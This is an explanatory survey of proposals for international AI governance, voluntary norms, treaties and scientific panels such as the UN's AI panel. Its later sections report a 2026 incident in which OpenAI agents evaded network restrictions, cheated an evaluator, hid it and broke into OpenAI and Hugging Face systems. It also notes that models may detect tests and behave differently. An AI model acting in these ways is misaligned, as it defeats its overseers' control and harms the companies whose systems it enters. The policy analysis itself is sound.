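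Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping is the best one. They suggest that the Commission and the Safety Project could naturally be combined, because a body that reviews evidence could also produce it, and that the Collaborative could grow into a leading centre for safety research. These possible mergers involve only the scientific and technological institutions.

### Schemes built around the United States and China

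A few weeks after Ho and colleagues' paper, *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed a division that gave companies a larger role. Ian Bremmer heads Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman then led the AI company Inflection AI. They argue that companies should attend international summits and sign any agreements because they control frontier AI, but that governments should keep a final veto.

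Their scheme has three regimes. In the first, a global scientific body, again modeled on the IPCC, would assess AI and its risks. In Eurasia Group's version, the United Nations would convene this body. In the second, the United States and China would work together to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading, and a third party would propose and police some of the limits. The third, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would try to prevent AI crises and respond to those that happened.

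Bremmer and Suleyman reject nuclear arms control as a general template, because AI is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon and private companies control it, but they would apply arms control methods to chips and data centres. These positions are compatible because hardware controls can make it harder to train a dangerous model but do little once the model exists, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The US-China track would deal with the hardware, and the Stability Board with models that had already spread. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the Board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

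The Financial Stability Board itself has no such power. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to look for weaknesses in the financial system, but it coordinates national authorities and cannot issue legally binding orders to them. Governments would have to grant the AI version this new authority. Bremmer and Suleyman say that voluntary pledges cannot replace binding regulation, but they do not explain what treaty would create the authority or how members would vote, and they propose no joint research organisation. Voluntary guidance would be enough for some lesser risks, though they do not assign it to any of the three regimes.

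Two schemes from 2025 and 2026 start with an agreement between the United States and China and build the rest around it. In July 2026 AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with an *AI 2040* writer, describes a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can manage. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes a recommendation that all major world powers join the deal.

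Under Plan A, companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly, rather than moving development into a single laboratory. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes the bargain as one about compute, which assumes that the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce high-end chips. Governments would make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. This should stop a small group of executives, officials or states from gaining a monopoly over superintelligence.

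In Gan's model, close rivals have less time to respond to cheating, so letting everyone catch up to the frontier would require faster detection than if one developer had a clear lead. Transparent research might make secret projects easier to notice, but Plan A still depends heavily on its checks on compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader restrictions and includes a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would set compute limits on training runs and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and how they are used. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

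Scher and colleagues are unusually open about the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. Countries would give up some beneficial AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the controls would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

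The two schemes therefore treat research in opposite ways, although both rely on the same two powers verifying each other's compliance. Plan A would spread knowledge of how to build advanced AI in order to make competition safer. Scher and colleagues consider some of that knowledge dangerous, so their treaty has to police researchers as well as data centres.

### From a shared laboratory to an American standards body

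Before the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for international bodies like the IPCC and CERN, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reports that by 2025 he was proposing a research laboratory like CERN and a monitor like the IAEA. He has also described a political body, modeled on the United Nations, where many countries would have a say in how AI systems are used.

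Leading scientists at the laboratory would take the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. The monitor would look for unsafe projects elsewhere, and the political body would decide what the technology was for. But Hassabis outlined this arrangement in interviews rather than in a written proposal, and Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) noted that he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate.

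He also left open whether companies such as his own would have to stop developing frontier models while the laboratory worked on them. If they could continue, a CERN for AI would be another competitor, although perhaps a more careful one. Miotti's proposal, summarised in *International AI Institutions*, would require them to stop. His Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, under a global moratorium on systems above a compute threshold, and would share its breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe.

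In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis was still talking about a laboratory like CERN, and said he thought he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. But his written plan that July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. It does not mention CERN, the IAEA or the United Nations.

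The new body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board. The process would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model. The body updates the benchmarks regularly.
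2. Companies voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safety measures.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

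The rule could apply to models from any country. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis told Axios that current AI-driven cyber risks are "warning shots" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

This plan is much easier to start than a new international laboratory because the United States could do it alone, but it has weaknesses that the earlier arrangement might have avoided. Companies would pay for the body and, at first, help it develop the tests that their own models had to pass, though Hassabis wants it to write independent tests later. The required test would apply only to release in one market, so a developer could avoid it by keeping its model for internal use or selling it only elsewhere. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI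 safety* questions why China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis presents the plan as a starting point for shared international standards, but gives no procedure for turning American tests into rules that other countries accept.

Other company leaders have reached similar positions. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI all want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to models it judges too dangerous. All three also want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 call for an international body like the IAEA.

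### How the schemes compare

The table sorts the main schemes by the three tasks. Research here includes scientific assessment as well as joint research.

| Scheme | Norms | Research | Enforcement | Main participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp and colleagues, 2019 | Legal coordinator | Intergovernmental panel; UN research organisation | None | UN members and other groups with a stake in AI |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Governance Organization | Commission; Safety Project; Collaborative | Possible monitoring by the Governance Organization | Different for each body |
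| Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023 | Voluntary guidance for some risks, with no body named | Global scientific body | US-China track with a third party; Stability Board | Governments and technology companies |
| UN advisory body, 2023–24 | Policy dialogue; standards exchange | Scientific panel | Postponed | All UN members |
| Hassabis's earlier arrangement, 2023–25 | UN-like political body | CERN-like laboratory | IAEA-like monitor | Many countries |
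| Hassabis, 2026 | US standards body | Testing by the same body | Required tests for the US market | US government and frontier companies |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Transparency about AI research | Open research in many countries | Verified slowdown | United States and China, then other major powers |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025–26 | Outside its scope | Ban on dangerous research | Training limits and chip tracking | Coalition led by the United States and China |

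The proposals overlap most on scientific assessment. Kemp and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, Bremmer and Suleyman, and the UN advisory body all want an expert panel that informs governments without giving them orders. This is also the part that governments have built. It requires the least of them, so its popularity is weak evidence that they will accept the other parts.

Most of the schemes also limit binding rules to the most dangerous systems. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Ho and colleagues want their Governance Organization to concentrate on advanced AI with significant global risks. *International AI Institutions* includes one exception, a proposal by Rumman Chowdhury, who also co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues. Her global body would cover every aspect of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and could order companies to change a model or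 stop its use. It would therefore have the same binding authority over ordinary ethical questions as over catastrophic risks.

The proposals differ more sharply on joint research. Kemp and colleagues want an international organisation to build useful AI, while the Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would work on making AI safe. The laboratory Hassabis proposed earlier would have built the most powerful systems. A government could support one of these projects and have good reason to oppose another, even though people compare both the Safety Project and Hassabis's laboratory to CERN.

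The proposals also differ on whether the body that writes the rules should enforce them. Ho and colleagues allow the Governance Organization to do both, and Hassabis's 2026 plan would have one body write the tests and do much of the testing. His earlier plan separated the monitor from the political body. Bremmer and Suleyman would have a third party police the limits between the United States and China, but they do not say who it would be or how it would get either government to accept a finding that the government had cheated.

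## How voluntary norms on transparency and bias work

Many documents on AI ethics include some version of the norm that a company should disclose how it tested its system for bias. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, might publish how it checked whether women rank below equally qualified men. Several groups have to act before such a norm changes anything, and any of them can drop out. Experts draft it, governments adopt it, legislators or companies turn it into rules, and companies report on what they did. Other people then have to read the reports and complain about the bad ones.

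### From a draft to a company's report

The OECD drafted its AI Principles quickly. More than 50 experts from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the principles. A committee of member governments approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it in May. UNESCO took two years. Its member states asked for a text in November 2019, and around 300 people attended the online meetings in April and June 2021 that prepared the draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021).

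The OECD text does not plainly require organisations to publish bias tests. It lists harmful bias among the risks that organisations using or operating AI should manage. A separate principle calls for "meaningful information" about AI systems, appropriate to the context. Organisations should explain the data and reasoning behind a decision, but only "where feasible and useful". They should also give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge the result. This could be read to include the results of bias tests, as a rejected job applicant might argue, or only an explanation of her own score, as the company might answer.

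The OECD can pass a Decision, which legally binds every member that does not abstain, but its members chose a Recommendation for AI. A Recommendation is a political commitment only for the governments that adopt it, with an expectation that they "will do their best". A government that adopts it and then does nothing has broken no law.

Next, somebody has to turn the norm into a rule for companies, as the EU did in its AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to examine their training data for possible bias and to keep technical documentation that covers tests for discriminatory effects. The documentation is for regulators, and the Act does not require the company to publish it, so the rejected applicant may never see the results. In a country without such a law, the company decides whether to test for bias, what to test and what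 to publish.

Companies can then report on their own conduct. The main international channel is the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that companies answer structured questions based on the code's eleven actions, on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not review or verify them. If the maker of the hiring software described one successful bias test and left out two that went badly, the OECD would not check. Companies can also choose not to take part. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) says the G7 asked the OECD to monitor only organisations "choosing to implement" the code.

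The last stage is peer pressure. Customers and journalists can compare the reports, and governments can compare their policies at the OECD or at the UN's new Global Dialogue. This pressure probably works best on a company whose customers care. A large employer that fears discrimination lawsuits may well ask for bias tests before it buys hiring software, and a supplier that has none could lose the contract. The pressure works much less well on a company whose buyers never ask. Some companies may find reporting useful anyway. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants in the first round described several internal benefits, though companies that volunteer for a scheme are likely to speak well of it.

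### Four instruments compared

The table compares the four main international instruments. Only the Council of Europe's is a treaty.

| Instrument | Content | Membership or use | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Principles on human rights, transparency, fairness and human oversight | All member states, 194 in 2025 | Readiness assessments in nearly 60 countries by 2025 |
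| OECD Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Five principles, and five recommendations to governments | 47 adherents | Report to the OECD's Council within five years of a revision, then at least every ten |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI | 60 reports by 19 November 2026 | Voluntary reports that the OECD does not verify |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | 21 signatories, one ratification | A conference of the parties, once the treaty is in force |

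UNESCO's Recommendation has by far the widest membership. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that concepts in the text such as fairness and accountability remain open to interpretation, and that countries are still at an early stage of putting it into practice. The main tool for this is the readiness assessment, in which UNESCO works with a government to assess how prepared the country is and draft an action plan.

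These assessments can help a government that lacks the staff or laws to regulate AI. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), for example, reports that the country had no finalised national AI strategy. But most of the countries assessed are in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, where few frontier AI companies are based. Governments also take part in their own assessments. India's technology ministry presented its country's report together with UNESCO, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026). Taking part makes a government more likely to act on the findings, but it also makes the assessment a poor way to expose a government that has broken its commitments.

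The OECD's Principles have fewer adherents. In December 2023 these were the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. China and India had not adhered, although both belong to the G20, which welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD committee that reports on how well the Principles are working also proposed them, which gives it a reason to judge them favorably. In 2024 it concluded that governments were implementing the Principles and that they remained fully relevant but needed updating for generative AI. Its next report is due in 2029.

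The Hiroshima code is the only one of the four written for companies. The OECD's public list shows 25 reports from the 2025 round and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, but not Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. In May 2026 the OECD redesigned the reporting framework to attract more small organisations and ones that only use AI, so a rising number of reports does not mean that the code covers more frontier developers.

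When the OECD (2026) launched the new version, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to report. By 19 November, 20 had reported. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those that had not. The 1 September deadline was only for inclusion in the OECD's next review. Companies can still file at any time, and those that never do face no penalty.

### The binding treaty

The Council of Europe convention should be the strongest of the four, but it had still not taken effect in late October 2026, when the Dutch government's treaty database showed the European Union as the only party to have ratified. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must still not act in ways that would defeat its purpose, even before ratifying. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the AI convention "expressive hard law". It has the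 form of binding law, but for now it works mainly as a signal, giving governments a reputation for supporting the first binding AI treaty without yet having to change their own laws.

Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. The first is routine, since ratification can require a vote in parliament, agreement between ministries and new legislation. The second is that ratification would activate the conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but would interpret the treaty and monitor how states carried it out. Over time, its interpretations could become expectations that are awkward to ignore. If governments are hesitating for this second reason, they take even weak supervision seriously.

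The convention lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, so ratification would not settle what the maker of hiring software has to do. A state can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. In the declarations in the Dutch database, Norway says it will apply the obligations to private companies, the EU says it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chooses other appropriate measures. The same company could therefore face treaty obligations in Norway and much looser requirements in Ukraine, while both governments fully comply with the treaty.

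In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's coverage of public authorities and companies to the setting in which states negotiated it. Hoxtell sees the loose design as an advantage, because broad, technology-neutral principles should remain useful as technology changes. But if each government can define its own duty, the other parties have little basis for holding it to account.

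### Whether companies and governments keep their promises

The best evidence on voluntary norms is about companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero does not prove that a company's security was bad, because the researchers counted only public information and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its models. It has less excuse for withholding information when it has promised to be transparent.

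A second test is whether companies published what they had promised to publish. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain publicly how they would stay below them. If they could not, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the safety framework they had promised. Publishing a framework is easy, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. It is much harder to know whether a company would cancel a profitable model, since each company sets its own thresholds.

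*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how open companies are, whether or not they have promised openness. The index team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the team wrote reports on six more. It scored all 13 out of 100 and considered companies' replies to their scores before finalizing them. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the other twelve averaged about 36. IBM's score suggests that a company can be far more open than most and stay in business, though IBM's business differs from that of a company selling a popular chatbot.

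The results show that companies keep some of their promises and that the differences between companies are large, but not that the promises made a difference. Neither of the studies of pledges compares companies that signed with similar companies that did not, and OpenAI might have published just as much without its pledge to the White House. Either way, companies that make a public commitment should also disclose how they are meeting it, in a form that others can verify, as the White House study recommends.

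There is less evidence about governments, and most of it comes from governments themselves. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* reports that by May 2023 they had submitted more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions to an OECD database, and it describes these initiatives as following the AI Principles. The Principles had fewer adherents than that, so some governments were acting in line with them without having signed up. The difference may also mean that the Principles are broad enough to fit almost any AI policy. The count doesn't show how many initiatives governments enforced, or whether any company tested its hiring software as a result.

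### Why technical standards are easier to agree on

Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, finds that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to work together on ethical standards in international organisations. She attributes the difference to who the members are, which issues they discuss and what type of game, in the game-theory sense, they are playing. Her empirical analysis is preliminary, but it fits the argument that agreeing on a shared format is mostly a coordination problem.

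Bias testing has both a technical and an ethical part. Engineers from rival countries could probably agree on how to calculate the gap between the rates at which a system selects men and women. Their governments might still disagree about which groups deserve protection and how large a gap is acceptable. A standards body could therefore publish a common way to measure bias and leave those choices to each country. Companies could run one test for several markets, even if the same result passed in one country and failed in another.

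Money may be part of the explanation. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) finds that technical standards, such as those for programming languages and data exchange, encourage companies to invest, whereas frameworks on privacy and AI's effects on society discourage investment. A government that wants to attract AI companies therefore has a reason to send its engineers to meetings on technical standards and to be cautious in meetings on ethics. The ethical frameworks may still be worth having, because some of the investment they discourage may be in products that would have harmed people.

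But technical standards are also political. Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, calls them "a major battleground" on which states compete for the power to set standards, and describes China's approach as guided by the state but led by companies. The engineers who work on standards may therefore have their government's interests in mind. Zhu's account and von Ingersleben-Seip's can both be right, because two states may compete over whose format is adopted and still prefer either format to having none in common.

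### Does soft law become binding law?

Critics of soft law say it requires only what the least willing government will accept. A text that 194 states can all accept is indeed unlikely to require much of any of them, and the wording of existing texts gives the critics some support. The OECD's includes the qualifier "where feasible and useful", and the preamble to the UNESCO Recommendation says that dealing with ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development".

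The critics also say that voluntary codes let companies look responsible with little effort. The Hiroshima framework is open to this criticism because organisations that report can receive recognition under a "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD states that this recognition neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code, but a customer who sees the brand on a company's website may not know that.

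Defenders of soft law reply that it is quick, that governments can revise it and that it often becomes law later. They are right about speed. The OECD adopted its Principles about eight months after its experts first met, while the Council of Europe convention has been open for signature for more than two years and is still not in force. They are also right about revision. In 2023 the OECD wanted its definition of an AI system to cover generative AI clearly. The responsible committee approved a new definition on 16 October and the OECD's Council adopted it on 8 November, which would be close to impossible for a change to a treaty.

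The OECD's definition of an AI system is a good test of the claim that soft law becomes binding. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI through a list of software techniques, but the final Act replaced the list with wording very close to the OECD's. The OECD says the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition in their laws, rules or guidance.

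A voluntary text thus shaped a binding one, and the change mattered because a definition decides which products a law covers. The influence also went the other way. One of the OECD's 2023 edits replaced "real" with "physical", partly to match other international processes. The OECD was drafting alongside lawmakers, so it had a reason to choose words they would accept.

A definition places no duty on anyone. EU legislators created the duty to examine hiring software for bias, and they had a large market to regulate and regulators to enforce the rules. The OECD Principles may have made that duty easier to write, and they gave other governments a common vocabulary, but they did not give unwilling governments a reason to pass such a law. Nearly half of the 47 adherents are outside the EU, and signing the Principles does not oblige them to follow the EU's example.

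The convention was meant to make principles binding on a wider group of states, but so far only the EU, which already had its own law, has ratified it. Around the start of December 2026, the equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge" and called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls from gender bias.

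## How scientific panels assess AI risk and report to governments

Better evidence about the dangers of AI could persuade a government that sees no need for limits, but only if the government trusts the people who assembled the evidence.

The IPCC has assessed climate change and reported to governments since 1988. Its procedure is slow, mainly because it includes steps that make it harder for a government to reject the findings.

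### How the climate panel works

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. In each cycle it writes several long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers.

Governments start by agreeing on an outline for an IPCC report. They and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau, which the governments elect, picks the authors. In 2018 it picked 721 for the sixth assessment. A government that helped set the questions, and whose own scientists are among the authors, can't easily dismiss the answers as somebody else's politics. But the first volume of that assessment, on the physical science, came out only in August 2021, more than three years after the bureau chose the authors.

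The authors then write drafts based mainly on peer-reviewed work. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to consider every comment, and the 2021 volume received more than 78,000. This catches mistakes, and critics can't complain that they were ignored. It also forces the authors to stop adding new studies well before they publish. The 2021 volume covered research that journals had accepted by the end of January, so it was six months out of date when it appeared, which does little harm for a subject like ocean temperature.

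Authors also rate their confidence in each main finding, from very low to very high, based on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement among studies is low, medium or high. If they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Each term therefore means the same thing in chapters by different authors. The ratings take less time than the reviews, though the authors have to agree on each one.

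In the last step, government delegates and authors meet to go through the summary line by line. Each line needs consensus, so any government can hold up any sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. The meeting for the 2021 volume lasted two weeks. By the end of the process, every member government, including the big oil exporters, has agreed to the wording and can't credibly disown it later.

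Governments can also use the approval step to remove what they dislike. In 2014 they could not agree on figures showing emissions by country income group, so they cut the figures from the summary. The material stayed in the full report, where fewer people would see it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

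A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which is far too long for AI. According to one study cited by the UN's AI panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

### Two assessments of AI

Two international efforts have tried to adapt this model to AI. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

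| | IPCC | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, effects and responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks |
| Choice of experts | Bureau chooses from nominees | General Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list | Chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers |
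| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Voluntary contributions and existing UN resources | UK government |
| Timetable | Six to seven years per cycle | Yearly report, with briefs in between | Yearly report, with short updates in between |
| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None |

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Advisers from more than 30 countries and several international organisations comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the text. Planning for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* began in February 2025, a year before it came out. The report covers misuse of AI, malfunctions and wider effects on society. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio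 told a session in February 2026 that the rapid rise of autonomous AI agents was a notable change since the previous edition. Agents are AI systems that can plan and act towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision.

The UN panel covers a wider subject, and its members are chosen more formally. Anyone could apply, and the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly then appointed 40 of them for three years. Under rules the Assembly had set in advance, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Bengio, from Canada,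 and the journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines.

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, on condition that the UN publishes the contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund donated for the first report. With only four donors, losing one could matter, and the panel's members may well know which donors they depend on.

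The panel first met in March 2026 and had a preliminary report ready for July. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. This is a much weaker form of consent than the IPCC's, but it is why 40 people from very different fields could finish in about three months.

### What the UN panel found

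In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Part of the problem is that models may have memorised test answers during training, and many tests have become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

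The panel also describes who controls the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable models. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

The panel says that the gap between AI's abilities and effective ways of managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It finds no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. But it gives no probability for catastrophic outcomes, and its executive summary has no confidence ratings for any finding. A minister therefore can't tell whether "may" means one chance in three or one in a thousand.

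The IPCC's ratings would work for some of the panel's findings. For example, one study found that employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel concludes that research doesn't yet clearly show how AI affects jobs, which the IPCC would probably rate as low agreement and low confidence.

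Because its scope is broad, the UN panel covers problems that a report on frontier risks could easily leave out. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides", an ordinary error that could kill a patient.

Governments should not treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio helps lead both and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for some of its most important claims. One of these claims is that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act before they have the evidence or wait for it and perhaps act too late. Another is that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

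### How fast the panel can respond to an incident

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows how quickly the panel can work. It covers events between May and July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

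Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. The panel released its brief on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks later, which is less time than the IPCC takes to select a report's authors.

The panel saved time by drawing on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluation group METR, and wider research instead of investigating the incident itself. It also saved time by publishing the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it can replace later. The Council on Foreign Relations had pointed out in June that such briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports.

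The panel also could not report on incidents until the companies disclosed them. The agents' activity began in May, while the panel was still drafting its July report, but the panel has no right to learn of an incident before a company chooses to reveal it.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that all three conditions researchers had warned about were present in this case: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but makes no recommendations. It also does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood.

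The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is bolder, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a sweeping conclusion to present alongside a study of one incident, even with wider research behind it. Government delegates reviewing the text line by line would almost certainly have softened that sentence, and their review might have delayed its publication until the next incident.

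In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's choice of case as well as its language. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a problem with the model, and that holding companies liable would be a better response than technical fixes. They also object to reading agents' written reasoning as evidence of a humanlike mind.

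The panel anticipated part of this. The brief states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from companies' choices, and it discusses civil liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. The press release also says the companies overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control, but the two explanations lead to different policies. The space the panel gives to each explanation therefore matters, even though it recommends neither policy.

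### From the panel to the Global Dialogue

The panel must present its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its co-chairs may also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended the two-day session, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

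The co-chairs of the session, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and infrastructure decide which countries benefit.
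- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The four areas keep much of what the panel said about unequal access, but none is about losing control of advanced AI. That is consistent with what governments had asked for. In written submissions before the session, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

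Governments did not agree on much else. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement. According to the analysis, access to AI technology is the only recurring theme likely to produce real commitments.

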